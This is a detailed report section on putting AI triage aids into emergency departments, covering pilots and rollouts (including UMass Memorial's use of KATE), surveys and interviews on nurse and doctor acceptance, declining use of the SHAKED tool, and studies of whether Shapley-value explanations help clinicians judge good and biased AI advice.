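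Nurses must have an explicit right to override the aid without asking permission. Staff also need to know how to report a fault, and when to ignore the aid and triage as they did before. Unlike an ordinary disagreement about urgency, a recommendation that seems to be based on another patient's vital signs is a software fault that staff should report at once.

New staff probably need the most help. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) cites a study across 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians found a model's output harder to interpret. New staff are also the most likely to miss the original training session, so a single session before launch is not enough in a department with high turnover.

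### Before or after the nurse chooses a level

TriageGO shows its recommendation before the nurse assigns a level. KATE alerts her only afterwards, and only if its own level differs.

If the aid shows its recommendation before the nurse chooses a triage level, she has its help with every patient. But once she has seen the recommendation, neither she nor the hospital can know what she would have chosen alone. So if 90% of final levels match the aid's, the aid may be very good or the nurses may be copying it.

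If the aid shows an alert only after the nurse has assigned a triage level, and only when its own level differs from hers, she judges independently and her judgement is recorded. The hospital can then count how often an alert changed a level and how often the change was right. Nurses also get fewer interruptions. However, no alert appears when the nurse and the aid make the same mistake. An alert that does appear can feel like a correction, and the nurse may already have moved on to the next patient.

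Late alerts can also have little effect. Saleem and colleagues describe a tool that warned doctors when they ordered a scan of doubtful value. The warnings added 24 seconds on average, and doctors changed only 0.1% of all imaging orders because of them. Most orders presumably triggered no warning, so the share of warnings that led to a change was higher than 0.1%.

For a first pilot, it is probably better to have the nurse choose before seeing the aid's recommendation, because this shows what she would have done without the aid. The results of TriageGO and KATE can't show which order is better, since the two tools also differ in their data, labels and the hospitals that use them.

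### From one department to several

After a successful pilot, a hospital group can introduce the aid one department at a time. Unexpected problems then affect fewer patients, and staff can fix them before the next department starts. TriageGO went live this way in three departments of one American health system between May 2021 and April 2023.

Levin and colleagues, who include the tool's developers, compared the 180 days before the aid started in each department with the 180 days after. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and they attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the aid after adjusting for other differences. The two periods fall in different halves of the year, so winter illness could distort the result for any single department. The staggered start dates reduce this problem, but three departments are too few to remove it. A larger group of departments could introduce the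 aid in random order and compare those that have it with those still waiting for it.

Once the aid is in routine use, the project team is no longer there to answer questions. The hospital then finds out whether nurses keep using the aid sensibly and whether anyone still checks its accuracy.

### The UMass Memorial rollout

UMass Memorial Medical Center in Worcester, Massachusetts, began using KATE in February 2023. Nearly all the public information comes from Ken Shanahan, the hospital's senior director of emergency medicine, and from a press release that also quotes Mednition's chief executive. None of these accounts quotes a staff nurse or a union official.

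Shanahan joined in 2020, when COVID-19 and a mental health crisis were bringing in more patients. A nurses' strike at nearby Saint Vincent Hospital sent others to UMass. Some of the department's experienced nurses moved to a new hospital-at-home programme, and others left for travel nursing. Admitted patients waited in the emergency department for beds upstairs, and Shanahan considered the waiting room the hospital's biggest risk.

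The hospital invited bids and compared several products. It chose KATE partly because nurses could keep their usual triage process and, according to TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage*, needed no additional training. That may be true of operating KATE, since the alert appears on the screen, but nurses still need to learn its weaknesses. For example, it will sometimes flag a patient whose triage level is already right. Shanahan describes a patient whose heart races because hospitals make him anxious. KATE may flag the heart rate, and the nurse is right to keep the level she assigned.

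The whole process took about a year. The hospital involved nursing leaders and union representatives early, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Facing ED headwinds, UMass Memorial found relief in triage overhaul*. Nurses feared that managers would use KATE to punish mistakes. Experienced staff also worried about inaccurate alerts and their own liability. Managers took these concerns to the Massachusetts Nurses Association and the local bargaining committee. They answered that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. Shanahan said in the Worcester Business Journal's *Since becoming first in nation to implement new emergency room AI program*, "It's not to get anyone in trouble. It's to have your back."

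Shanahan says KATE proved useful on its first day. The hospital had earlier investigated a serious triage error and drawn up a plan to prevent another. That day, a patient arrived with the same complaint and a nurse made the same error, but KATE flagged it and the nurse immediately corrected the triage level. In the first few weeks, another nurse rejected an alert, and the patient had a seizure about 20 minutes later. Shanahan says the staff "were definitely sold at that point". Both stories are plausible, but a hospital director is more likely to remember these cases than the alerts that nurses rightly rejected.

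KATE may also have ended a workaround. Some nurses had been giving sicker patients a less urgent level so that they would go to the rapid flow area, where a clinician would see them sooner. These patients often needed hours of care and clogged the area. Shanahan says the practice has stopped. If so, the alerts stopped something nurses had been doing deliberately and with good intentions, so their wish for assurances about discipline is understandable.

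The hospital's figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. Triage accuracy rose from 55% to 65% in nearly 18 months, and Shanahan later told TechTarget that it had reached 65 to 70%. The hospital also updated its ESI in the same period, so KATE may not account for the whole increase. Neither article says who decided the correct levels. If KATE's own levels were the standard, the increase would only mean that nurses agreed with KATE more often.

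Fewer patients left without being seen, but other improvement projects were under way at the time. Reports of triage-related incidents also fell, which could mean fewer incidents or less reporting. An internal review found that KATE could have flagged sepsis patients an hour earlier than the usual process. Silent running can provide this kind of result, but the result doesn't show that anyone received antibiotics sooner.

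In April 2025, UMass Memorial Health announced that it had extended KATE to five more emergency departments, for a total of seven. More than two years had passed since the pilot began, which is a sensible pace for such a tool.

Talking to the union early was probably the best decision in the rollout, but the promise about punishment depends on managers keeping it. None of the accounts mentions a written rule on who may look up an individual nurse's overrides. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital have since won AI protections in their contract. Concerns also remain in Massachusetts, where a memo from the state nurses' association raised fears about liability and gaps in training, according to Hoodline's *Beacon Hill Showdown Mass Nurses Blast Hospitals Over Safety Staffing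 and AI* (2026). That complaint was statewide and not specifically about UMass.

### How little research reaches live use

Most published research stops well before a rollout like this one. In their September 2026 review of decision support in emergency departments, Saleem and colleagues found that 8 of 20 studies had reached live or prospective evaluation, while 7 relied only on old records. Among the 18 studies that gave enough detail about implementation, only 3 tools were in full use and 12 were in development or pilot testing.

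Even these numbers may be too favorable. The search looked specifically for work on implementation, so the share across all emergency AI research is probably lower. A prospective study can also keep its output hidden, and then it provides no evidence of how staff respond. On the other hand, the search ended in February 2025, so it misses newer work. The review covers far more than triage, including chest X-rays and hepatitis screening, and did not formally assess the studies' quality.

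There is even less evidence from live use for language processing. Srirag and colleagues surveyed 46 papers in August 2026 and found no system deployed in an emergency department's workflow. Only one study collected its data alongside live care. Five of the papers dealt with triage, and many of the others described methods that might suit emergency care but that nobody had tested there.

Emergency departments already use language processing. KATE, which analyses the text of nurses' notes, has been running at UMass since 2023. Commercial tools have reached patients ahead of the published research, so hospitals rely heavily on vendors and on one another for evidence.

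## Why experienced nurses and doctors accept or reject the aid

Once an aid is running, its effect depends on the nurses and doctors. They may intend to use it, use it or trust it, but not necessarily all three. A nurse may plan to keep using the aid but ignore it on a busy night. Another may follow it every day because her manager expects her to, yet trust few of its recommendations. A doctor may trust the aid but not open it because doing so takes too long.

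| | Meaning in triage | Usual measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Willingness to go on using the aid | Questionnaire | Whether the nurse then does so |
| Use | Opening the aid or acting on its recommendation | System logs | Whether she believes the recommendation |
| Trust | Willingness to rely on the aid without checking everything | Interviews and rating scales | Whether the aid deserves it |

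This section uses a common definition of trust cited in *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage* (Steerling, Svedberg and colleagues, 2025), a study of Swedish primary care. People trust something when they make themselves vulnerable to what it does because they expect it to do something important for them, whether or not they can monitor it. By that definition, a nurse who repeats every step of the assessment before accepting a recommendation is using the aid but not yet trusting it.

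### The technology acceptance model

Many surveys of acceptance build on the technology acceptance model, which the information systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989. In this model, people's beliefs about how useful a tool is and how easy it is to use shape their attitude to it, which shapes their intention to use it, which leads to use. A nurse who thinks that an aid catches patients she might miss and needs no extra typing should therefore like it, plan to use it and end up using it.

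Later models add influences such as pressure from colleagues, support from the organisation, enjoyment and habit. Another theory, task-technology fit, focuses on whether the tool suits the job. For example, a tool can be easy to use but give its prediction too late to help with triage.

Surveys test the last link in the chain, whether intention leads to use, less often than any other. The model also suits tools that people choose to open better than tools that appear automatically. TriageGO shows a recommendation for every patient, so nurses who dislike it see its advice as often as nurses who like it. For such a tool, what matters is whether the advice affects their decisions.

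Steerling and colleagues think acceptance models are too narrow for AI and that researchers should study trust where people work. They describe a model that divides trust into a reasoned part, based on whether the system seems understandable, competent and reliable, and an emotional part, based on faith and attachment. The emotional part matters more when people know little about the system, as most nurses do in the first week.

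### What goes with a nurse's intention to use an aid

*Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention* extends the acceptance model to triage. Between June and August 2025, the researchers invited all 196 eligible triage nurses at nine Shanghai hospitals to complete a questionnaire, and 162 gave usable answers. All nine hospitals had the same aid, which takes vital signs from the hospital's information system, analyses the chief complaint and recommends one of four triage levels. Nurses can override the recommendation.

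The questionnaire used three statements, rated from 1 to 7, to measure each of six factors: attitude, intention, task fit, explainability (whether the aid gives understandable reasons), perceived risk (worry about clinical errors, unclear law and professional accountability) and psychological safety. Psychological safety meant a nurse's belief that she could use, question or override the aid, or report a concern about it, without blame.

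| Link | Standardised coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task fit and attitude | 0.483 | 0.387 to 0.574 |
| Psychological safety and attitude | 0.401 | 0.294 to 0.512 |
| Explainability and attitude | 0.385 | 0.280 to 0.484 |
| Attitude and intention | 0.629 | 0.526 to 0.710 |
| Effect of perceived risk on the link between attitude and intention | −0.139 | −0.255 to 0.021 |

The first row means that if two nurses gave the same answers on psychological safety and explainability, but one scored a standard deviation higher on task fit, that nurse's attitude would tend to be about half a standard deviation more favourable. Multiplying two links gives the association along the whole chain, which for psychological safety and intention is 0.401 × 0.629, or about 0.25. This is modest, but large enough for a hospital to care about. Together, the three beliefs accounted for 57.2%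 of the variation in attitude, and the model accounted for 41.0% of the variation in intention.

Nurses who worried more about errors and liability were hardly less willing to use the aid. The coefficient linking a favourable attitude to the intention to use the aid was 0.767 for nurses with low perceived risk and 0.490 for those with high perceived risk, so worry may have weakened that link. But the confidence interval for this effect includes zero, so it could be due to chance.

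The survey was cross-sectional (each nurse answered once), so it cannot show what caused what. Feeling safe to question the aid may lead nurses to like it. But a nurse who already likes the aid seldom needs to question it, so she has less reason to fear blame. A nurse who is content with her job may also rate everything highly. Following the same nurses over time, or comparing departments before and after a change in the override rules, would help separate these explanations.

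Which of the nine hospitals a nurse worked in accounted for an estimated 0% of the variation in psychological safety and no more than about 4% of the variation in any other measure. Nurses under the same management evidently disagreed about how safe it was to challenge the aid. The hospitals may have differed so little because they had similar policies, but a manager who has announced a no-blame policy still can't assume that every nurse believes it.

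The survey included no system logs, so nobody can check whether the nurses who intended to use the aid did so. It also didn't measure the aid's accuracy, so the results don't show whether favourable attitudes towards it were justified.

### What staff worry about

Interviews can reveal reasons that fixed survey statements miss. For *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026), Mao, Liu and colleagues interviewed 18 nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025. Ten of the nurses had used an intelligent triage system. Head nurses helped recruit the participants, which may have discouraged criticism.

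*Medical practitioner perspectives on AI in emergency triage* (Townsend, Plant and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with nine British practitioners in the summer of 2022 about DAISY, a system still under development. DAISY's designers wanted patients to enter their symptoms and take their own measurements with connected devices. A set of rules devised by a medical expert would then produce a report with possible diagnoses and suggested tests, and a practitioner would approve, amend or reject it. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because the participants had to imagine the system and AI has changed a great deal since then.

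Both groups saw advantages. The Shanghai nurses liked the idea of a quick suggestion and a consistent standard whoever is on duty. The British practitioners hoped that a basic history taken in advance would shorten their consultations, and one thought patients might find it easier to tell a machine about domestic abuse. Townsend and colleagues used a language model to score the emotions in the transcripts and found that participants sounded more positive when discussing DAISY than across the interviews as a whole. But the participants were imagining a system without faults or queues, and four kinds of worry recur once people think about using such a tool.

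#### Responsibility for errors

One Shanghai nurse asked who would be responsible if she followed the system and a patient's treatment came too late. If a nurse overrides the system and its advice turns out to be right, the record will show that she rejected it. Nurses who had used an aid told Mao and colleagues that they could change its result, but that no clear rule set the limits of their authority to do so.

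Mao and colleagues think unclear rules affect junior and senior nurses differently. Junior nurses may follow the aid with complex patients because they lack experience. Senior nurses can see that a recommendation is wrong but may hesitate to change it, fearing a dispute afterwards. None of the quoted interviews shows a senior nurse hesitating for this reason, so this is an interpretation rather than a finding. If it is right, unclear rules would discourage the people best able to catch a bad recommendation from correcting it. UMass Memorial's promise about overrides addressed the same fear.

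Liability was also a prominent concern in *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage: perspective of human professionals* (Petrica, Marza and colleagues, 2026), an online survey of 151 people recruited through professional networks in Romania. A statistical method sorted them by their general attitude to AI into a cautious group of 39, a balanced group of 77 and an enthusiastic group of 35. Medical respondents in the balanced group had few concerns apart from liability and accountability for errors. Medical respondents in the balanced and enthusiastic groups worried less about explainability than the technical respondents did. This is surprising because so much of the research concentrates on explainability.

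Petrica and colleagues' results are a poor guide to emergency departments. Only 24 respondents had a background in emergency medicine, and 50 of the 82 medical respondents were still students. They conclude that enjoyment of AI drives enthusiasm, because enjoyment averaged 6.86 in the enthusiastic group and 3.41 in the cautious one. But they calculated enjoyment from two questions that had helped to sort people into those groups, so the sorting itself produced much of the difference.

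#### Patients who don't fit the pattern

The British practitioners repeatedly mentioned patients who look ill although their measurements are normal. One called the readings "just numerical values" and said that a clinician can sometimes tell at a glance that someone is very sick. Another watched for patients who looked grey or were unusually quiet. The Shanghai nurses doubted that a system could fully assess patients with several conditions at once.

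This is a sound objection to an aid like TriageGO, whose inputs leave out appearance, but it doesn't show that intuition is reliable. The interviews don't record how often a bad feeling about a patient proved right, and people remember the times when it did. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente could see their patients and still under-triaged some of the sickest. The nurse and the aid will probably miss different patients, so it makes sense to use both, provided that nurses don't give up their own impression when the numbers look fine.

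#### Extra work

Nurses who expect an aid to save time soon notice when it doesn't. One Shanghai nurse said that windows kept popping up while she entered a patient's details, and that five or six people were waiting by the time she finished. Another feared that the system would freeze at the busiest hour and lose what she had typed, forcing her to triage the patients again by hand. Some who had used an aid wanted it to share data with the hospital's other systems so that nobody had to enter the same complaint twice.

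Staff who distrust an aid also create extra work for themselves by checking it. One British practitioner said of DAISY, "I would always double check everything it did", at least while it was new. That is prudent, but an aid cannot save staff any time if they check everything it does. Several participants wanted to see how often DAISY's diagnoses matched practitioners' before they relied on it, though nobody could say what percentage would be enough.

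Staff can keep duplicating a triage aid's work for years. Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, interviewed 14 professionals in Swedish primary care about an application that questions patients online, rates their urgency and suggests diagnoses. Managers had introduced it at least three years earlier, but staff regarded it as optional and tended to rely on patients' own words rather than the software's summary. One nurse still checked the guidelines from her previous triage job whatever the application suggested. Some professionals had also spent time helping the company improve the product, then learned that senior management was replacing it as part of a new contract for electronic records.

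Steerling and colleagues appear to have used the same interviews with professionals, adding 12 patients, so the two Swedish studies shouldn't count as independent evidence. Steerling's team found that trust depended partly on whether patients could and would describe their symptoms accurately. This probably matters less in an emergency department, where a nurse can question the patient and take measurements.

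#### Loss of skill

A nurse who always sees a recommendation first gets less practice at forming her own judgement. She may not notice the loss until the system goes down or makes a serious error with a patient. The most direct warnings come from senior doctors and developers at an Israeli health conference. The Hebrew article *First Interpret It Yourselves, Then Turn to AI* (Hadar, 2026) reports that they feared trainees' skills would erode and doctors would approve the machine's output without scrutiny. The title's advice resembles KATE's design, in which the nurse chooses first.

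Shahaf (2026), in the Hebrew article *Humans Make More Mistakes*, reports a similar warning from Shahar Shelly, who developed an aid called SHAKED for emergency doctors. Shelly said that doctors' ability to think unaided could weaken, and proposed leaving one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. These warnings are informed opinions voiced at conferences, not measurements of lost skill. They are mostly about diagnosis by doctors, and triage nurses may keep more of their skill because they must still examine every patient.

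### Whether experienced staff resist most

The evidence gives little support to the idea that the most experienced nurses and doctors resist the aid most strongly, even though they have the most confidence in their own judgement and the longest-held habits to change.

A systematic review of nine studies of electronic triage systems, presented at a nursing conference in Hong Kong in March 2026, found that nurses with more experience and training were more accepting of the systems and more willing to use them. Acceptance was high overall, and it rose with how easy nurses found the system and how much they thought it helped their decisions, much as the technology acceptance model predicts. However, electronic triage also covers systems that make no predictions. It can include software that only guides a nurse through an existing scale, and an experienced nurse has less reason to object to that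 than to software that makes its own assessment of the patient. The finding also combines experience with training, although hospitals can provide training much faster than nurses can gain ten years of practice.

The Shanghai survey found no significant differences in attitude, intention, perceived risk or any other measure between nurses with different amounts of emergency experience. This result is more relevant because all the nurses were using a predictive aid. But only 25 had more than ten years' experience and only 22 had less than three, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference. It would also have excluded any nurse who had left triage rather than work with the aid.

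In the Romanian survey, senior professionals were more divided than other respondents. Of the 46 seniors, 14 (30%) were in the cautious group, 14 (30%) in the enthusiastic group and 18 in the balanced group. Among everyone else, 24% were cautious and 20% enthusiastic. Most of the seniors were technical staff and only 15 were medical professionals, so these figures are weak evidence about senior nurses.

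Experience may affect why staff accept or reject an aid more than it affects overall acceptance. A new nurse may welcome the reassurance but struggle to tell when the recommendation is wrong. A nurse with 20 years at the triage desk may need less reassurance, and her objections are more likely to be about particular patients she has seen a system mishandle. Managers who attribute those objections to age or stubbornness lose some of the best information available about the aid's weaknesses.

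### SHAKED and the fall in use

SHAKED, which combines several large language models, suggests diagnoses and treatments to emergency doctors at Rambam Health Care Campus, a hospital in Haifa. It does not recommend triage levels. Its four-week pilot, published in *Nature Medicine*, is especially useful here because the researchers tracked how often doctors used the tool instead of only asking for their opinions.

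*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a pilot covering 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, one with SHAKED and one without. Expert reviewers rated 99 of 100 sampled outputs as clinically appropriate, and the researchers detected no adverse events. Yet adoption among doctors fell steadily from 68% to 30% over the study period.

Use also fell within each shift. Every additional hour at work reduced the odds that a doctor would open SHAKED by 28%. Odds are the chance of doing something divided by the chance of not doing it, so this is not the same as a fall of 28 percentage points. Suppose a doctor has a 60% chance of opening the tool at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5. After four hours the odds would be:

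1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40

That is a chance of about 29%. After eight hours it would be about 10%.

Yesil, a doctor who runs a health AI company, blames fatigue and an interface that adds work when the department is busy. This could plausibly explain the decline within a shift, although a fuller waiting room or more patients whom the doctor has already assessed could also explain it. It doesn't explain the decline over four weeks, because doctors start each shift rested and tiredness alone should produce the same pattern in the last week as in the first. The novelty may have worn off, or doctors may have learned which patients SHAKED could help with.

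The second possibility has some support. Doctors had about three times the odds of using SHAKED when a radiology consultation was involved, so they were choosing when to open it. If a doctor ignores the tool for a sprained ankle but opens it for a patient with a puzzling scan, total use falls while the benefit per use may rise. The average adoption rate would also fall if doctors were giving up on the tool, so it cannot be used alone to tell the two cases apart.

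The pilot found no clear gain in speed, with patients staying 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant. Syfrah (2025) reproduces a trial registration that appears to describe the same project, with Shelly as principal investigator and length of stay as the primary outcome. If it does, the identical average stays are the pilot's main result. Doctors had access to SHAKED but did not use it throughout, so this result does not show what consistent use would have achieved. The registered design was also observational, so the two units may have differed in other ways.

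SHAKED's developers claim much larger effects than the pilot found. ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reported in July that the system had been in use for six months. The developers said it had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialist consultations by 25 minutes. These figures may cover different patients and a longer period than the pilot. But the pilot had a comparison group, so its results deserve more weight until the developers explain the difference.

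*Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, a small pilot outside the emergency department, also found that clinicians' opinion of a tool can rise while their use of it falls. The median score for willingness to recommend the tool rose from 7.5 to 8 out of 10, while the median number of prompts per working day fell from 2.0 to 1.5. Ratings alone would not have shown that decline. Only 20 clinicians answered the first survey and 17 the last, so the changes could be due to chance, and the clinicians reported their own use.

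Staff who rarely use an official tool may still accept AI. After Israel's health ministry restricted AI tools in hospitals, doctors switched to AI on their personal devices, according to physicians and AI experts quoted by Hadar (2026) in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*. The hospital's logs would have shown less use even though the doctors were still using AI, and the switch created new risks to patients' privacy.

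Doctors opened SHAKED less as the shift went on, which also complicates Shelly's idea of making doctors complete one step themselves. The extra step might protect their skills, but it would add effort to a tool they were already using less. A triage aid that displays its recommendation automatically avoids part of this problem because nobody has to open it. But nurses can still stop reading the recommendation, and a log of what appeared on the screen would not show whether they had read it.

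## What explanations and case feedback do for trust

A nurse who doubts a recommendation can judge it either by reading the reasons on the screen or by finding out later what happened to the patient. Researchers have concentrated on the reasons, but the little evidence that compares the two suggests that outcomes have more effect on how much people rely on a machine's advice.

### How Shapley values divide a prediction

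In an invented example, a model uses only age, complaint and oxygen saturation to estimate a patient's risk of needing critical care. It estimates a 14% risk for a 74-year-old woman who is short of breath and has an oxygen saturation of 91%. The average patient's risk is 2%, which leaves 12 percentage points to divide among the three inputs.

The method first works out what the model would predict if it had only some of these details, using other patients' records to fill in the rest:

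- age alone gives 3%, the complaint alone 4% and oxygen alone 6%
- age and complaint give 6%, age and oxygen 8%, and complaint and oxygen 11%
- all three give 14%.

How much a detail adds depends on which others are already included. Oxygen adds 4 percentage points if it comes first (from 2% to 6%) but 8 if it comes last (from 6% to 14%), because low oxygen raises this model's prediction more when the patient is also older and breathless. A detail's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across all possible orders.

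| Order in which details are added | Age | Complaint | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, complaint, oxygen | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Age, oxygen, complaint | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Complaint, age, oxygen | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Complaint, oxygen, age | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Oxygen, age, complaint | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Oxygen, complaint, age | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **2** | **4** | **6** |

The averages always add up to the full difference, here 12 points. Ten inputs can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, so real software uses methods that avoid trying them all.

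TriageGO turns these values into plain language for the nurse. A simple way is to rank the values, drop the small ones and put the rest into a template. The nurse might read "Level 2 recommended: oxygen saturation 91%, shortness of breath, age 74". This takes a second or two to read, but it omits the estimated risk of 14% and the fact that oxygen saturation counted three times as much as age.

Clinicians can learn to read Shapley values fairly easily. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians the values for real sepsis cases. The participants interpreted them correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, and all 30 preferred the screen that included them. The study did not test whether the values improved clinicians' decisions.

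### What the reasons leave out

A Shapley value does not identify a cause. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of deaths in intensive care in which a visit from a priest strongly predicted that the patient would soon die, presumably because priests were visiting patients who were dying. Knowing this is useful because the model could go wrong if visiting habits changed, but keeping the priest away would not help the patient. Mistaking a predictor for a cause is easier at triage. If the nurse gives the breathless woman oxygen and enters the new reading, the estimated risk will fall, even though the problem with her lungs remains.

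A Shapley value is also not a reason from a guideline. The ESI handbook tells nurses to consider level 2 when an adult's saturation is below 92%, so in this case the two happen to agree. At 93%, the model might still recommend level 2 because similar patients did badly, but the nurse would find no matching rule in the handbook.

The method also gives no warning when the model is unsuited to a patient. It will divide any prediction among the inputs, even for a patient with a rare condition that was missing from the training records, and the contributions will still add up to the prediction. If a model underestimates the risk of severe allergic reactions, the explanation will still list factors that support the low score. Explanations are better at exposing bad data. If the screen gives "oxygen saturation 71%" as the main reason and the nurse measured 97%, she can see at once that the model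 used a wrong value.

Another method can give different reasons for the same prediction. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, warns that explanations like these are approximations of the model and can be unstable. Occlusion, for example, removes one detail at a time and records how far the prediction falls. For the invented patient it would give 8 points for oxygen, 6 for the complaint and 3 for age, which add up to 17 instead of 12. Neither set of numbers is wrong, because the two methods measure slightly different things.

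How an explanation is presented may matter more than the method used to generate it. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students reported better understanding and more trust with occlusion than with Shapley values. Once the researchers took format into account, most of that preference seemed to be for text over charts. *AI Triage in Primary Care* argues that explanations should help staff trust the aid to the right degree, not persuade them. It recommends a short list of the main reasons, an indication of uncertainty, and consistent reasons for nearly identical patients.

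### More trust without more influence

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors follow advice more closely when it comes with reasons. Unlike emergency department triage, the task was to decide who should get a scarce intensive care bed. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 32 doctors at the Medical University of Vienna each had four hours to review the paper records of 59 real, critically ill patients. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computer's estimate, gave a second estimate and then chose between intensive care and palliative care.

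The doctors believed that two AI systems were advising them, only one of which gave reasons. Both displayed the same preset estimates, and the researchers randomised which system appeared for each patient, so any difference in influence would have to come from the explanation or from chance.

The study measured influence as *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (initial rating − final rating) ÷ (initial rating − advice)

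A doctor who starts at 60%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 53% has moved 7 of the 20 points, which is a weight of 0.35. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means the doctor fully accepted it.

The explanation did not make the advice more influential. The median weight doctors gave the advice was 0.31 with an explanation and 0.35 without one (p = 0.115), a small difference in the opposite direction to the one the researchers expected. In 30% of cases the doctors did not move toward the advice at all, and when they did, they typically moved about halfway. The weight stayed steady through the session, even though the median time per patient fell from 198 seconds for the first to 152 for the last.

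However, the doctors recalled trusting the explaining system more. When the researchers asked them in February 2023, at least seven months after the sessions, those who remembered gave it a median trust rating of 7 out of 10 and the other system 4. Ratings recalled after so long are weak evidence, but the gap is large for two systems that gave identical advice.

A bigger complication is that the explanation wasn't accurate. It was a graphic of the factors that had supposedly shaped the estimate, but it mixed real factors with fictional ones, and the researchers had generated the displayed values at random. The experiment therefore tested whether something that looks like an explanation makes advice more influential, and it can't show what accurate reasons would do. Some doctors rightly questioned the factors on the screen, and their suspicion may have hidden a benefit that accurate reasons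 would have had.

The random values make the trust ratings more worrying. Doctors remembered trusting one system more because of reasons that contained no reliable information about the patient. If a hospital asks its nurses whether explanations increase their trust, they will probably say yes, even if the explanations are no good. The hospital could learn more by showing some nurses shuffled reasons for old cases and checking whether their decisions change. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test of this kind, in which clinicians chose insulin doses for ten cases without knowing that the reasons were faulty.

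### Whether reasons help staff reject bad advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave clinicians some bad advice. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states read cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. After two cases without AI, each clinician was due to see three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model the researchers had biased. About half also saw an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction.

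Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have helped a little or made things worse. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

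The figures also give a rough idea of how much bad advice would cancel out the benefit of good advice. If the effects stayed the same at any mix of the two, an AI without explanations would stop being useful once about one in five of its predictions was biased, and an AI with explanations once about one in three was. The estimates are too uncertain to put much weight on that difference, but they aren't evidence that explanations are useless.

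A sentence about vital signs may be easier to check than a heatmap, but a written explanation can still leave a model's bias undetected. Age is a good reason to worry about a breathless patient, so a nurse who reads "age 82" cannot tell that the model is giving age far too much weight. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking is sensible when plausible explanations usually accompany correct advice, but a biased model can produce them too.

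Apparently no published experiment has yet given triage nurses both good and bad recommendations, with and without reasons. The closest newer work is on medical images. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the gain from the heatmap was not statistically significant. DHInsights (2026) reports on an August 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin lesions with the help of explanations, including text written by a language model. In some situations the explanations did more harm than good.

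### What acute-care clinicians ask to see

Staff still want explanations. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025 for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Acute Care*. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases their trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

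Trust also depended on the patient. Three-quarters of respondents said they would trust AI for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for an emergency patient whose problem nobody had yet identified. Most people at a triage desk are in the second group, but only 13 of the 57 respondents worked in emergency departments. Most of the others worked in intensive care.

The team also interviewed six nurses, three doctors and two advanced practice providers, and showed them pairs of mock alerts. The alerts suggested a different intravenous fluid for patients with an infection, so they concerned treatment rather than triage.

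| Design choice | Preference among the 11 |
|---|---|
| Alert that clinicians opt into, or one they must opt out of | 10 preferred opting in |
| Short recommendation, or a fuller one with a link to the evidence | 7 preferred the fuller one, and 2 wanted a short message with a link |
| Alert that mentions AI, or one that doesn't | 8 preferred no mention of AI |

These preferences are only a starting point for a design, because each pair differed in several ways at once, everyone saw the pairs in the same order, and several team members were involved in the trial that supplied the alerts.

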